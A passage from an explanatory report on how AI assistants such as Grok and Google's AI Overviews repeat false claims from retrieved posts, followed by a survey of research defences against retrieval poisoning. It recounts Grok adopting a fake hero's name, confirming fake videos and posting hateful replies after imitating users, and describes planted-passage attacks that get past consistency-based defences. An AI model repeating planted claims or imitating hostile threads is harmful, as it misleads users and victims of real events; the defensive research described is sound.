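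DFRLab did not check all 130,000 posts for accuracy, so the study gives no overall error rate. Its findings on accuracy come from a few viral posts that many people asked about. The most detailed case is an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which had more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and a few more said it showed damage at another airport. Some replies contradicted each other within the same minute. Others claimed the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

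The earliest sign of the note is a screenshot from 2:39 pm. Grok started citing the note a minute later, and 67 replies used it as evidence that the video was inauthentic, though some later replies still treated the video as real. The citations show that Grok was using the note, but because this is a before-and-after comparison, other corrections may also have contributed to the change in replies.

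Accurate news reports were less helpful with another AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok cited coverage from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN when it wrongly said the video appeared authentic. A report that missiles have hit a city makes such a video more plausible, but it doesn't show that the video is genuine.

Grok was more careful with a recycled joke. An X user claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. The user had posted the same claim earlier as an April Fool's joke, but the new post had over four million views, and many people took it seriously enough to ask Grok about it. In the more than 170 replies that DFRLab examined, Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. This avoided wrongly confirming or dismissing it, but mentioning the earlier joke would have told people more.

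Euronews (2025) found the same weakness with videos. Its fact-checkers identified three more viral AI-generated clips about that war that Grok had wrongly called authentic, including one of a supposed attack on the Israeli port of Haifa.

### A false name at Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them. The same day someone registered a website that imitated a newspaper called The Daily. The site published an "exclusive interview" with a fictitious IT professional, Edward Crabtree, whom it presented as the hero.

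Information Age, an Australian technology publication, traced how the name reached Grok. One user asked for the hero's real name, and Grok correctly answered that it was Ahmed. A second user then gave Grok the contents of the fake article, and Grok replied that Crabtree had disarmed the gunman and was in line for a medal. It later repeated the false name to others, including someone who had asked about writing a children's book. In the terms used for planted content, the second user ensured exposure by supplying the text, and Grok adopted the claim despite its earlier correct answer.

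Comparing the article with other evidence would have exposed its errors. *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (Atkinson, 2025) notes that the article dated the attack to Saturday afternoon, when the shooting began on Sunday evening. The article also said that the hero had pinned the gunman to the ground, but video shows the gunman walking away. Grok's replies improved as users corrected it. When Information Age asked, Grok named Ahmed and attributed the false name to The Daily, although other replies still occasionally repeated the false name.

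Grok also misidentified images of the attack, according to *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in The Star. It described the authentic video of Ahmed and the gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, and identified a photograph of Ahmed as an Israeli hostage. It said other footage from the beach showed a cyclone, and withdrew the claim only after a user pressed it to look again.

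### Misled by posts or by pictures

The Iran war of 2026 produced more errors of both kinds. On 5 March, Musk encouraged users to "fact check and ask questions about any post" with Grok. Three days later, a user posted a video of a fire at Glasgow's Central Station with a caption that placed it in Tel Aviv, and Grok confirmed that location. Grok also said that real footage of burning drainage canals in Tehran came from a 2017 wildfire in California. X's head of product told it to revise the answer in light of a Community Note, but Grok repeated the claim. The note in the airport case had helped, so visible corrections work only some of the time.

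The most serious case concerned a missile strike that killed at least 160 people at a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, on the first day of the war. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* (2026) reports that Grok attributed footage of the aftermath to Peshawar, Pakistan, in 2014. RTÉ describes another reply that attributed it to Kabul in 2021. The German broadcaster DW found the footage was authentic and looked entirely different from pictures of the Peshawar attack. As with the Kirk shooting, Grok's replies falsely dismissed a real event.

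| Grok's error | What was true | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Crabtree disarmed the Bondi gunman | Ahmed al Ahmed did | Text, from a fake article |
| The Bondi video shows a man on a palm tree | The video was authentic | Image recognition |
| Tehran's burning canals are in California | The footage was from Tehran | Image recognition |
| The Glasgow fire is in Tel Aviv | The station was in Glasgow | A false caption and a failure to recognise the place |
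| The Minab footage is from Peshawar or Kabul | The footage was from Minab | Image recognition, posts, or both |

These causes are inferences, since nobody outside the company has seen what Grok retrieved. One clue is whether the false claim existed before Grok made it. The name Edward Crabtree was already in use, and two systems are unlikely to have invented it separately. None of the reports mentions anyone describing the Bondi video as a man on a palm tree before Grok did. Better source weighting might have prevented the Crabtree error but could do little about the palm tree error, where the model failed to recognise what the video showed.

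The wording of a question can also change how a model interprets an image or video. ASL19 describes an AI-generated video of missiles raining down. When asked about it in English, Grok identified it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel, but when asked in Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question. A question that names an attack would then push the answer towards that attack, much as NewsGuard's leading questions did with text.

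Image errors continued in September 2026, when Grok repeatedly said that an altered photograph from a White House dinner for the Chinese president was authentic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the photograph, and Copilot said it had too little evidence. One photograph isn't enough to rank the four assistants, but it shows that the mistake was avoidable. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several models gave false answers about fake content both before and after it had published its own checks, so the availability of a reliable report doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

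### When Grok's checks are useful

Journalists have more reason to write about Grok's wrong answers than its right ones, so these cases are a poor guide to how often it is wrong. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, about ten points below the rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with one another, which was itself only 64%. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through developer tools did better, and their agreement rate had no statistically significant difference from the human one.

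The gap is smaller in a September 2026 paper by Renault and a larger team, which Wack and Warren cite. On 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. These figures suggest that Grok's checks are informative, but they also show how often professional fact-checkers disagree about a post.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading an AI fact-check changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew a check came from Grok, their response depended partly on their politics.

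Grok can also publicly tell people that a post they doubt is accurate, which Community Notes cannot do. X lets volunteers write notes saying that a post is not misleading, but never shows those notes under the post. Volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in Wack and Warren's study. Of the posts in the study on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% true. If Grok was usually right, about half of the doubts it settled were about accurate posts, and its answers could stop people from wrongly dismissing many such posts.

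The evidence that Grok was usually right is indirect. Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of the same posts. Where Perplexity could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. But two assistants that search the same web may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent corroboration. Readers often could not check Grok's answers, because only 30.4% named or linked to a source and another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

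Grok seems to do better when a professional has already investigated. ASL19 runs Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service that verified key footage from Minab soon after the strike. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok's references to the service rose from 3 on the day before the war to 147 on its first day, and reached 560, in 17 languages, by the ceasefire on 8 April. Some of the replies that cited Factnameh correctly identified the school. But the count includes only those replies, so it can't show how often Grok answered without finding the checks. ASL19 also has an interest in showing that its work reaches people.

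In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) writes that Grok may be more right than wrong over a large number of posts, but advises against trusting a single answer about fast-moving news or pictures of war. The averages above mix all kinds of posts, so the error rate in the first hours of a news story could be much higher.

Grok's popularity may also weaken one of the sources it relies on. According to Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis writes for, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that volunteers wrote and rated fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok joined X than the earlier trend predicted. Other changes during that time may have contributed to the drop. But if people ask Grok instead of writing notes, there will be fewer notes to correct answers like those about the airport.

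### How an assistant becomes its own source

*Circular sourcing* is a kind of non-independent sourcing in which support for a claim traces back to the assistant's own earlier output or to reports about it. The assistant makes a statement, people quote or discuss it, and a later search returns what they wrote as if it were separate evidence.

Google's glue advice shows the process from beginning to end. In May 2024 an AI Overview repeated a Reddit joke about putting glue on pizza, and Google stopped showing Overviews for the searches that had produced it. 9to5Google describes what happened next:

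1. News sites reported the mistake and quoted the advice, including the amount of glue.
2. Colin McMillen, a software developer, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza".
3. The search found the news reports, which matched the question because they discussed glue, pizza and an amount.
4. A new AI Overview used those reports as sources for how much glue to add.

The Verge got the same result before Google turned off Overviews for that search as well. The reports had presented the advice as an error, but the Overview repeated the advice and left out that it was wrong. The second error also had more respectable sources than the first, because several news sites now appeared to support an anonymous Reddit user's old joke. A system that favours newspapers or counts matching pages would have given the advice more weight than the original comment.

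Reports about an error don't always have this effect. After journalists exposed the hot-dog hoax, Grok described the article as a deliberate fake, and in later answers about Bondi it explained where the name Crabtree had come from. A report about a false claim contains both the claim and the correction, so the effect depends on whether the assistant repeats the correction along with the claim.

The first half of the circle, in which users spread an assistant's false answer, is well documented on X. In July 2025 Grok told users that a photograph of a girl seeking food in Gaza showed a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014. RTÉ reports that users repeated the answer and demanded that others flag the photograph as misinformation, though an Associated Press photographer had taken it in Gaza that month. In August Grok misidentified a photograph of a starving nine-year-old in Gaza as one of a child in Yemen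 in 2018, and people publicly accused a French politician of spreading disinformation for sharing it. After the Bondi attack, users shared a reply in which Grok called a photograph of a bleeding survivor staged.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that most of Grok's replies in 169,137 exchanges reached few people. But users can ask several times and share only the reply that suits them. If 31% of replies about a fake video wrongly confirm it, as in the airport case, and each reply is independent, someone who asks five times has an 84% chance of getting at least one confirmation. If that person posts only the confirmation, anyone searching X later would find a higher share of wrong answers than Grok gave.

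Grok could plausibly complete the circle by retrieving such a post and relying on it, but this is harder to prove. Grok can search posts on X, and a search that excluded its own account would still find other people's posts quoting it. The day after its error about the starving child, Grok gave the same wrong answer, according to AFP. It may have found posts repeating its first answer, or it may have misread the photograph again.

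The direction of influence is also unclear in the Minab case. ASL19 reports that some posts falsely traced the footage to earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan, the two countries Grok named in its wrong answers. Grok may have based its wrong answers on these posts, or its answers may have prompted them. Each could then have reinforced the other. Determining what happened would require the timestamps of every post and reply and a record of what Grok retrieved for each answer.

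xAI itself documented the circle in a third case. In July 2025 people asked Grok 4, then a new model, for its surname. Willison (2025), a programmer who tracks such changes, quotes the company's explanation. The model had no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about an earlier incident in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". It then gave that as the answer. The meme was accurate about what Grok had said, but Grok's having said it was no reason to think that it had a surname. The question was also a data void, since nobody had any cause to write about Grok's surname except as a joke.

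xAI responded by changing the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. For questions about Grok's own "identity, behavior, or preferences", the new text said that outside sources "cannot be trusted" and told the model to avoid searching. xAI also dealt with a related fault, in which Grok 4 had answered "What do you think?" by searching for the views of Musk or the company. A second new instruction said that answers must not come from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

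The ban on searching prevents circular sourcing when the question is about Grok's surname, because the company can decide the answer. It works less well for questions about behaviour. If someone asks whether Grok really called itself MechaHitler, news reports are better evidence than any information the model has about itself, but the ban rules them out. The ban also doesn't cover claims about the rest of the world, such as where a photograph of a child was taken.

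### Sixteen hours of imitation

The name "MechaHitler" came from a different kind of failure. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without prompting. According to xAI's account, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update had restored a set of old instructions at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. For 16 hours, these instructions made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

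xAI said it found the cause through ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It blamed three passages in the instructions. One told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to "Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

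In the July case, Grok imitated the manner and opinions of the people it was replying to, which a model can do without treating their posts as evidence. In the Crabtree case, it took a false statement as evidence and repeated it as fact. One way to tell the two apart is to ask the same question in a neutral conversation. A claim adopted from a search should reappear when the model runs the same search again, while an imitated opinion should not appear without the original thread. Checking sources would not have prevented the imitation, because the instructions concerned style and the posts could influence Grok whether or not they were credible.

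The second passage also combined understanding a post's tone with answering in that tone, which an assistant reading social media should keep separate. A model has to understand tone to recognise sarcasm, but it doesn't have to reply in the same tone, and it shouldn't do so in a thread full of hatred.

xAI's explanation is plausible and unusually specific, but the company did not publish the ablations, and it had reason to prefer a story about old code. RTÉ instead links the behaviour to an update that told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims and to treat media viewpoints as biased. The two accounts partly agree, since one of the lines that xAI blamed also encouraged Grok to offend. Musk gave a third description, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

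xAI removed the old code and rebuilt the system around it, but that did nothing about the screenshots and jokes that people had already posted. Those were what Grok 4 found when someone asked for its surname.

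## Defences inside the assistant

An assistant has to handle whatever posts its search returns, so its makers need defences between the search and the answer. They can have the model answer from each post separately and combine the results, give some sources more weight, count copied posts only once, or make the answer show who is claiming what. Intent prompts, neutral rewriting and training against repetition bias also work at this stage, but they only change how the model reads the posts.

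### Answering from each passage separately

Suppose someone asks whether a bridge is open, and the search returns ten posts. Seven come from commuters who crossed it that morning. Someone planted the other three to make people think it is closed. If the model reads all ten together, one planted post can change the answer, especially if it contains hidden instructions. If the model instead answers from each post separately, each planted post can corrupt only one of the ten answers, and a seven-to-three majority vote gives the right result.

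Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built a defence called RobustRAG on this idea. Votes are hard to count when answers are free text, because "Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or replies "I don't know" if the passage has nothing relevant.
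2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer.
3. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough of the answers.
4. The model answers the question again from those keywords, without seeing the passages.

Another version combines the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word.

The guarantee applies to one question at a time and to a fixed number of planted passages. Xiang and colleagues work out every answer the system could give, whatever the attacker writes, and certify the question if all of those answers are correct. In a simple vote, the right answer is safe if its lead among the honest passages is larger than the number of planted ones. In the bridge example, "open" leads by seven among the honest posts and the attacker can add only three votes for "closed", so "open" still wins. The guarantee holds even if the attacker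 knows exactly how the defence works. An ordinary test can't establish that, because a later attacker may use a better attack than the one tested.

The researchers tested RobustRAG on 100 questions about recent events, with ten Google results for each. With the small model Mistral 7B and no attack, the keyword version answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. With one planted passage in ten, its guarantee covered 38% of the questions, though it might still answer the others correctly under a real attack. When the researchers planted false claims, RobustRAG answered 72% correctly and the ordinary system 16%. The guarantee covered fewer questions as more passages were planted, and none at five in ten. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system to answer.

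Reducing answers to keywords loses information, and the loss matters most in long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole passages instead. The model again answers from each passage alone, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Software then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, and the model writes its final answer from that set. If two sets are equally large, the software chooses the one whose passages rank higher in the search results.

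On questions about recent events, GPT-4o mini with this defence was 76% accurate without an attack. When one of ten passages contained planted instructions, it was 70% accurate if that passage ranked first and 76% if it ranked last. An ordinary system fell from 77% to 49% in the first case and 64% in the second. Planted false claims produced a similar pattern. The main proof allows for at most one corrupted passage in five. The tie-break treats search rank as a sign of reliability, which may be reasonable for Google but is doubtful on a social network, where a popular joke can rank first.

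*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small groups of passages. It represents the meaning of each possible group as a point, finds the smallest region that contains more than half the points, and uses the group at the centre of that region. When 20% of the passages were poisoned, the attacker's answer appeared 1% of the time on a public set of search questions, and accuracy was 71%.

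The proof behind PRA-RAG requires more than half of all possible groups of passages to contain no planted passage. This is stricter than requiring an honest majority of passages. Ten posts form 45 pairs, and if three posts are planted, only 21 of the pairs (47%) are free of planted text. A system that compared pairs would therefore have no guarantee in the bridge example, even though seven of the ten posts are honest.

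### When most of the posts are jokes

Now suppose the parody post about the bridge has gone viral. The search again returns ten posts, but seven repeat the joke and only three come from commuters. The same vote is now seven to three that the bridge is closed. Reading the posts separately doesn't help, because the model still takes each joke to mean that the bridge is closed. ReliabilityRAG would keep the seven jokes as the largest consistent set and discard the commuters' posts.

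Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that useful honest passages have to outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person relying only on those passages couldn't answer correctly. They consider a small number of planted passages realistic because an attacker can't easily take over most of the top search results. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that heavy poisoning would cost too much.

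Both arguments are about attackers, who must spend money or effort on each false page. Fans write jokes for nothing, and a joke often trends because so many people have repeated it. An honest majority is therefore least certain on the subjects most likely to trigger a trending summary.

Relying on the majority can also fail in a data void, where honest people have posted nothing on the question. In RobustRAG's default settings for short answers, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers other than "I don't know", and it never needs to appear in more than three. If nine of ten posts are irrelevant and the tenth is a joke, the only answer comes from the joke, so its keywords are kept.

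An attacker can supply most of the passages a model receives by planting very few pages. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, planted three false passages for each of 1,000 factual questions, worded differently but supporting the same wrong answer. The model received only the five best-matching passages. At least one planted passage was among the five in 94.1% of cases. In 52.9%, all three were, so the attacker had a majority even though the false text was a negligible part of the whole collection.

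RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG barely helped. When the model received any planted text, the attack succeeded 51.2% of the time with either defence, compared with 57.6% without one. The success rate was 22.8% when one of the five passages was planted, 51.9% when two were and 59.1% when three were. Both defences also reduced accuracy on unattacked questions, from 32.8% to 21.6%.

Li and colleagues' own defence, CoordGuard, treats close agreement as suspicious, contrary to the usual assumption. It measures how similar the retrieved passages are to the question and to one another, then removes the tightest group. Removing such a group whenever one existed cut the attack's success rate from 57.6% to 16.7%. But it also removed passages from about 90% of harmless searches, and accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. A more cautious version, which removed only unusually tight groups, kept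 that accuracy at 31.5% but let 33.1% of attacks succeed. The check added only about 33 milliseconds.

In the bridge example, CoordGuard might remove the seven jokes when the joke is viral, but it might also remove the seven commuters' posts when someone has planted three fakes, because people who saw the same event naturally write similar posts. The researchers did not test an attacker who had optimised the false text against the whole defended system. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one highly ranked passage and gets past defences that compare passages to find agreement or clusters.

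An assistant therefore needs evidence besides the size of the majority, such as who wrote the posts or where they got the claim.

### Giving reliable sources more weight

If each commuter's post counted three times as much as a joke, the commuters would win the vote nine to seven. *Credibility-aware generation* attaches a credibility label to each passage and trains the model to use the label. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024), which introduced the method, found training necessary because labels in a prompt had little effect even on ChatGPT.

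Another approach changes the search ranking instead of the model. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance by a fixed weight for its source type: 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news and 0.40 for posts by ordinary users. The paper presents the weights as assumptions about health information, not as measurements.

Fixed weights can push eyewitness posts out of the results. A witness's post with a relevance of 0.9 would score 0.36, while a news article with a relevance of 0.5 would score 0.375 and rank higher. During a fire, that article might be about last year's fire. The weights also wouldn't change the vote about the bridge, because all ten posts come from ordinary users and have the same weight.

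Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate a weight for each individual source. Their system, RA-RAG, does this in advance, without human fact-checkers:

1. It answers a set of factual questions from each source separately, and starts by giving every source equal weight.
2. For each question, it treats the answer with the most weighted votes as correct.
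3. It rates each source by how often the source's answers match those results, ignoring questions on which the source has nothing relevant.
4. It turns the ratings into new weights and repeats the second and third steps until the weights settle.

When someone asks a new question, RA-RAG works down its list from the most reliable source until it finds four with relevant information, then takes a weighted vote. In a test with 1,000 sources, stopping at four cut the amount of text the model processed by 99%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

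The researchers also simulated nine sources, with good ones right 90% of the time and hostile ones 10%. Once more than four sources were hostile, simple voting deteriorated badly, while RA-RAG held up much better. RA-RAG could still fail if most of the sources repeatedly published the same falsehoods, because its first round is itself a simple vote, so those sources would confirm one another and gain weight. *CrEst* (2025), which scores documents by how well they agree with the others in a search, acknowledges that it can overrate bad sources when most of the results are unreliable.

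In the most relevant test of RA-RAG, Hwang and colleagues collected 244 posts from January 2025 by an X account that posts breaking news. Of these, 180 were true. RA-RAG estimated the account's reliability at 66%, fairly close to the true 74%. It judged 79.5% of the posts correctly, but calling every post true would have been correct for 73.8%. For claims by two politicians, whom the press had covered thoroughly, it was right 93% and 95% of the time. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy on the X posts to a shortage of other sources on recent events.

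Weighting posts by their source's reliability assumes that a source's record is a good guide to its next post. Hwang and colleagues note that someone may hack a reliable account and post false claims before the system updates its rating. A truthful person may also make a joke. Someone who has just seen a fire may have no record, and an assistant that treats unknown sources as unreliable will ignore that witness.

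### Counting copies once

The three commuters could also outvote the jokes without extra weight. If the seven jokes are copies of one post, an assistant that counts them as a single source has three votes for "open" and one for "closed".

Metales and colleagues tested this approach with real news articles. Their software groups reports that seem to be copies into a chain and passes only the earliest report in each chain to the model. It first looks for shared wording, but this misses articles that a language model has rewritten, so it then lists the names, dates, figures and quotations in each report. If fewer than 40% of these details in a later report are new, the software treats that report as a copy.

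The researchers inserted true and false claims into 15,084 articles and had two small models judge each claim. The table shows the percentage of claims each model accepted.

| Claim | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, in copied articles | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| False, in rewritten articles | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
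| False, in rewrites with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| False, from two sources that colluded | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |
| True | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |

Removing copies greatly reduced the number of false claims that both models accepted. The result for copied articles somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers had found those articles with the same software that removed the copies. The rewritten articles were a fairer test. An attacker who adapted by adding invented names and quotations got more false claims through, but still far fewer than without the defence. Removing copies had no effect on colluding sources, because neither had copied the other.

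Removing the copies slightly reduced the share of true claims that phi4 accepted, but it reduced Llama's share by 10 percentage points. Llama tends to accept whatever appears most often, so repetition had led it to accept true claims as well as false ones.

The test for names and figures wrongly matched only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it matched only 17% of the reports that journalists had rewritten from a shared source, such as a press release, because journalists usually add details. Fans who retell a joke also add details, so the test might miss many of their versions.

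Lee and Kim (2026) found in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* that a filter based on shared words caught every group of near-identical planted passages but none of the reworded groups. A filter based on meaning caught 86% of the reworded groups at a setting that wrongly flagged 1.8% of pairs of honest passages on the same topic. At a setting that caught 99% of the reworded groups, it wrongly flagged 12% of the honest pairs.

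Rewording also made the false claim more convincing. Lee and Kim gave the model Qwen2.5-72B ten passages for each question, six of them planted. The model gave the attacker's answer 4% of the time when the planted passages were near-identical and 23% when they were reworded.

A detector can fail even if it misses few copies. If it catches 92% of them and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten copies gets through is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and that copy looks like a second source. In practice, misses tend to cluster. When Metales and colleagues generated 20 sets of ten rewrites, the test for names and figures let at least one through in only 15% of the sets, compared with the 46% expected if misses were independent. But a viral joke may have thousands of versions, so some will almost certainly get through.

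The same study comes closest to measuring the loss of eyewitness reports. In a simulation, Metales and colleagues tried a simple rule that accepted a claim only if two separate chains supported it. The rule blocked true claims that had a single source. When these made up 80% of true claims, it accepted only 22% of all true claims and still let through more than 40% of the copied lies. In the same situation, giving phi4 one report per chain and letting it decide lowered the share of true claims accepted by only 2.6 points. Independent corroboration is useful evidence for a model to weigh, but requiring it blocks reports from lone witnesses.

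Short posts carry a risk that the articles did not. The test for names and figures treats a text that contains neither as a copy of any earlier report it is compared with. If a second witness posted "smoke everywhere, get out", the test would therefore treat that post as a copy of the first witness's.

Other systems try to trace where a claim came from. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) adapts a method from Islamic scholarship that judges a saying by the chain of people who passed it on. The system records the chain behind each claim and counts two claims as corroboration only if their chains have no common source. It correctly withheld credit in all eight checks designed to catch false corroboration. But it needs a record of the chain, which is missing when someone pastes a joke into a new post on X instead of reposting it, which would link back to the original.

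### Showing the conflict, naming the source or declining

The defences so far are meant to help an assistant choose the right answer, but it doesn't always have to choose. If it finds seven joke posts and three posts from commuters, it could write: "Three people say they crossed the bridge this morning. Many others are sharing a parody post that says it is closed." This is accurate whichever side has more posts, and it tells the user more than "open" or "closed" would.

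*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) sets out rules for when to answer in this way. A model first labels each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting one or irrelevant. If any document supports an answer, the model has to give the best-supported one and show the conflict. It may decline only when the documents together can't answer the question, not just because they disagree. These rules would stop an assistant from saying only that sources differ when it has a good answer. But a joke about the bridge also seems to support an answer, so if the search found nothing else, the model would have to repeat the joke's claim.

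*EvoTrustRAG* (2026) uses software to ensure that answers show conflicts between retrieved passages. The system extracts the factual claims from the passages, groups those that conflict, and tries to explain each conflict, for example by a change over time. If it can't, a final check rejects any answer that gives one side without mentioning the conflict. Handling a conflict requires five extra model calls and adds 1.7 to 1.9 seconds. Questions without a conflict skip most of this work, so a joke can get through if every retrieved post repeats it. The posts behind the story about Klay Thompson's bricks may all have repeated the same joke.

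Attribution can still help when the posts are unanimous. The best headline would have been "Users are joking that Thompson threw bricks", but a model has to recognise the joke to write it. When the model is unsure about intent, it is safer to write "Many accounts are posting the same story about Thompson and bricks", because the model only has to notice the copying and the statement is true whether or not the story is a joke.

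Attribution depends on the software keeping the authors' names and on readers paying attention to them. It can also be wrong, as when Meta AI credited a fake video to Le Point. Attribution does not make bad advice safe either. Reddit Answers, for example, attributed its comment about heroin to a single user.

Declining to answer is the most cautious choice, but models don't decline reliably. Metales and colleagues gave two models false claims about invented people and let them answer "Unsure". With one report, phi4 was unsure about 68% of the claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 89%. With three copies of that report, the figures fell to 4% and 41%. When a note explained that the copies came from one source, Gemini was unsure about every claim.

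Without the "Unsure" option, the same warning note made Gemini reject every claim, true or false. An assistant that did this would wrongly dismiss true eyewitness reports that had not yet been confirmed. Letting the model answer "unconfirmed" avoids this mistake, so the option is as important as the warning.

Telling a model to be careful can make it endorse more false claims. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one passage per question and added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. The share of answers that endorsed the false claim rose from 35% to 61% on one set of questions and from 42% to 55% on another. They used an older model, Llama 3 8B, and current ones may respond better. Still, the result is a reason to test such a prompt before relying on it.

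They had more success with their adaptation of TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and then resolves conflicts among the rest. On the first set of questions, it reduced endorsements of the false claim from 35% to 11%. The researchers read the 40 answers in which the false claim had appeared or disappeared, and found that TrustRAG had prevented 16 endorsements and introduced six new ones.

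Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that make the system decline to answer when its search results look abnormal. One based on retrieval scores stopped 59 of 60 false answers when only one of the retrieved passages was planted. It stopped none when five were planted, because they filled all the results and left no genuine passages for them to stand out from. Search results that all repeat the same joke could look normal for the same reason.

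The order in which an assistant applies these defences therefore matters. If it had merged the copies of the Thompson story first, the model would have received one unsigned story about bricks instead of hundreds. Both models in Metales and colleagues' experiment usually expressed uncertainty when they were given a single report and allowed to do so. Merging copies would not work for the earthquake jokes if users had written their own versions, so the assistant would have to recognise the joke or find a source other than the users telling it.

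## Labels, account checks and company rules

Search companies and social networks can also act before a post reaches the model. They can keep a joke out of the search results, put a label on it, remove a fake account or show no AI answer.

### Google's repairs after the glue and rocks answers

When Grok gave bad answers, xAI rewrote the model's instructions. Google instead changed which pages its model receives and when the model answers. In its 2024 post about the errors in AI Overviews, Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements, and it described four of them.

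| Google's change | Effect on the assistant | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Better detection of nonsensical queries | No AI answer appears | A sensible question whose best match is a joke, such as how to stop cheese sliding off a pizza |
| Less satire and humour | The model receives fewer jokes | Satire that the filter misses, perhaps because a serious website has republished it |
| Less user-written content in answers that could give misleading advice | The model receives fewer forum posts | The same advice quoted on a news site |
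| Limits on queries for which Overviews had been less helpful | No AI answer appears | Queries on which nobody has noticed a problem |

The gap in the third row has mattered in practice. An AI Overview repeated the glue advice and cited news reports about the original mistake.

Google also said it already aimed not to show AI Overviews for hard news. Leaving out the AI answer prevents it from misreporting an event or wrongly dismissing a true report, but people then have to sort through the ordinary search results themselves, when those may be mostly rumours.

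Google gave no figures in its post on what the repairs achieved. It did say that AI Overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, but that figure covers harmful, obscene and similar content, so it doesn't measure how often an Overview takes a joke literally. The only outside evidence is an informal test by a Lifehacker reporter, who tried about two dozen searches soon after the errors and saw no Overviews, even for simple searches that Overviews had answered correctly before. If that was typical, Google reduced its errors partly by showing fewer Overviews, which also removed good answers.

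### Google's rule against manipulating AI answers

Google's spam policy covers planted content. In May 2026 the company revised its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), this clarified existing rules and added no new ones. Google uses software and human reviewers to find violations, and sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. A lower rank makes the model less likely to retrieve a planted page, but doesn't change how likely it is to adopt the page's claim after retrieving it.

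The rule depends on the author's purpose. As worded, it would cover the hot-dog article, which Germain wrote to change what AI tools said, but not the jokes about glue and rocks, because they were written years before AI Overviews existed. The policy therefore defends against attempts to steer AI answers, but doesn't address cases where an AI tool misreads an author's intent.

Even planted forum posts are a difficult case. Google's policy counts spammy posts and comments as spam, and notes that site owners are often unaware of them. But Google also generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its website. If it presumes the same of forum threads, a planted thread on Reddit initially benefits from the reputation of millions of honest posts. Google could lower the rank of Reddit as a whole, but that would lower the rank of honest posts too.

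### Parody labels on X

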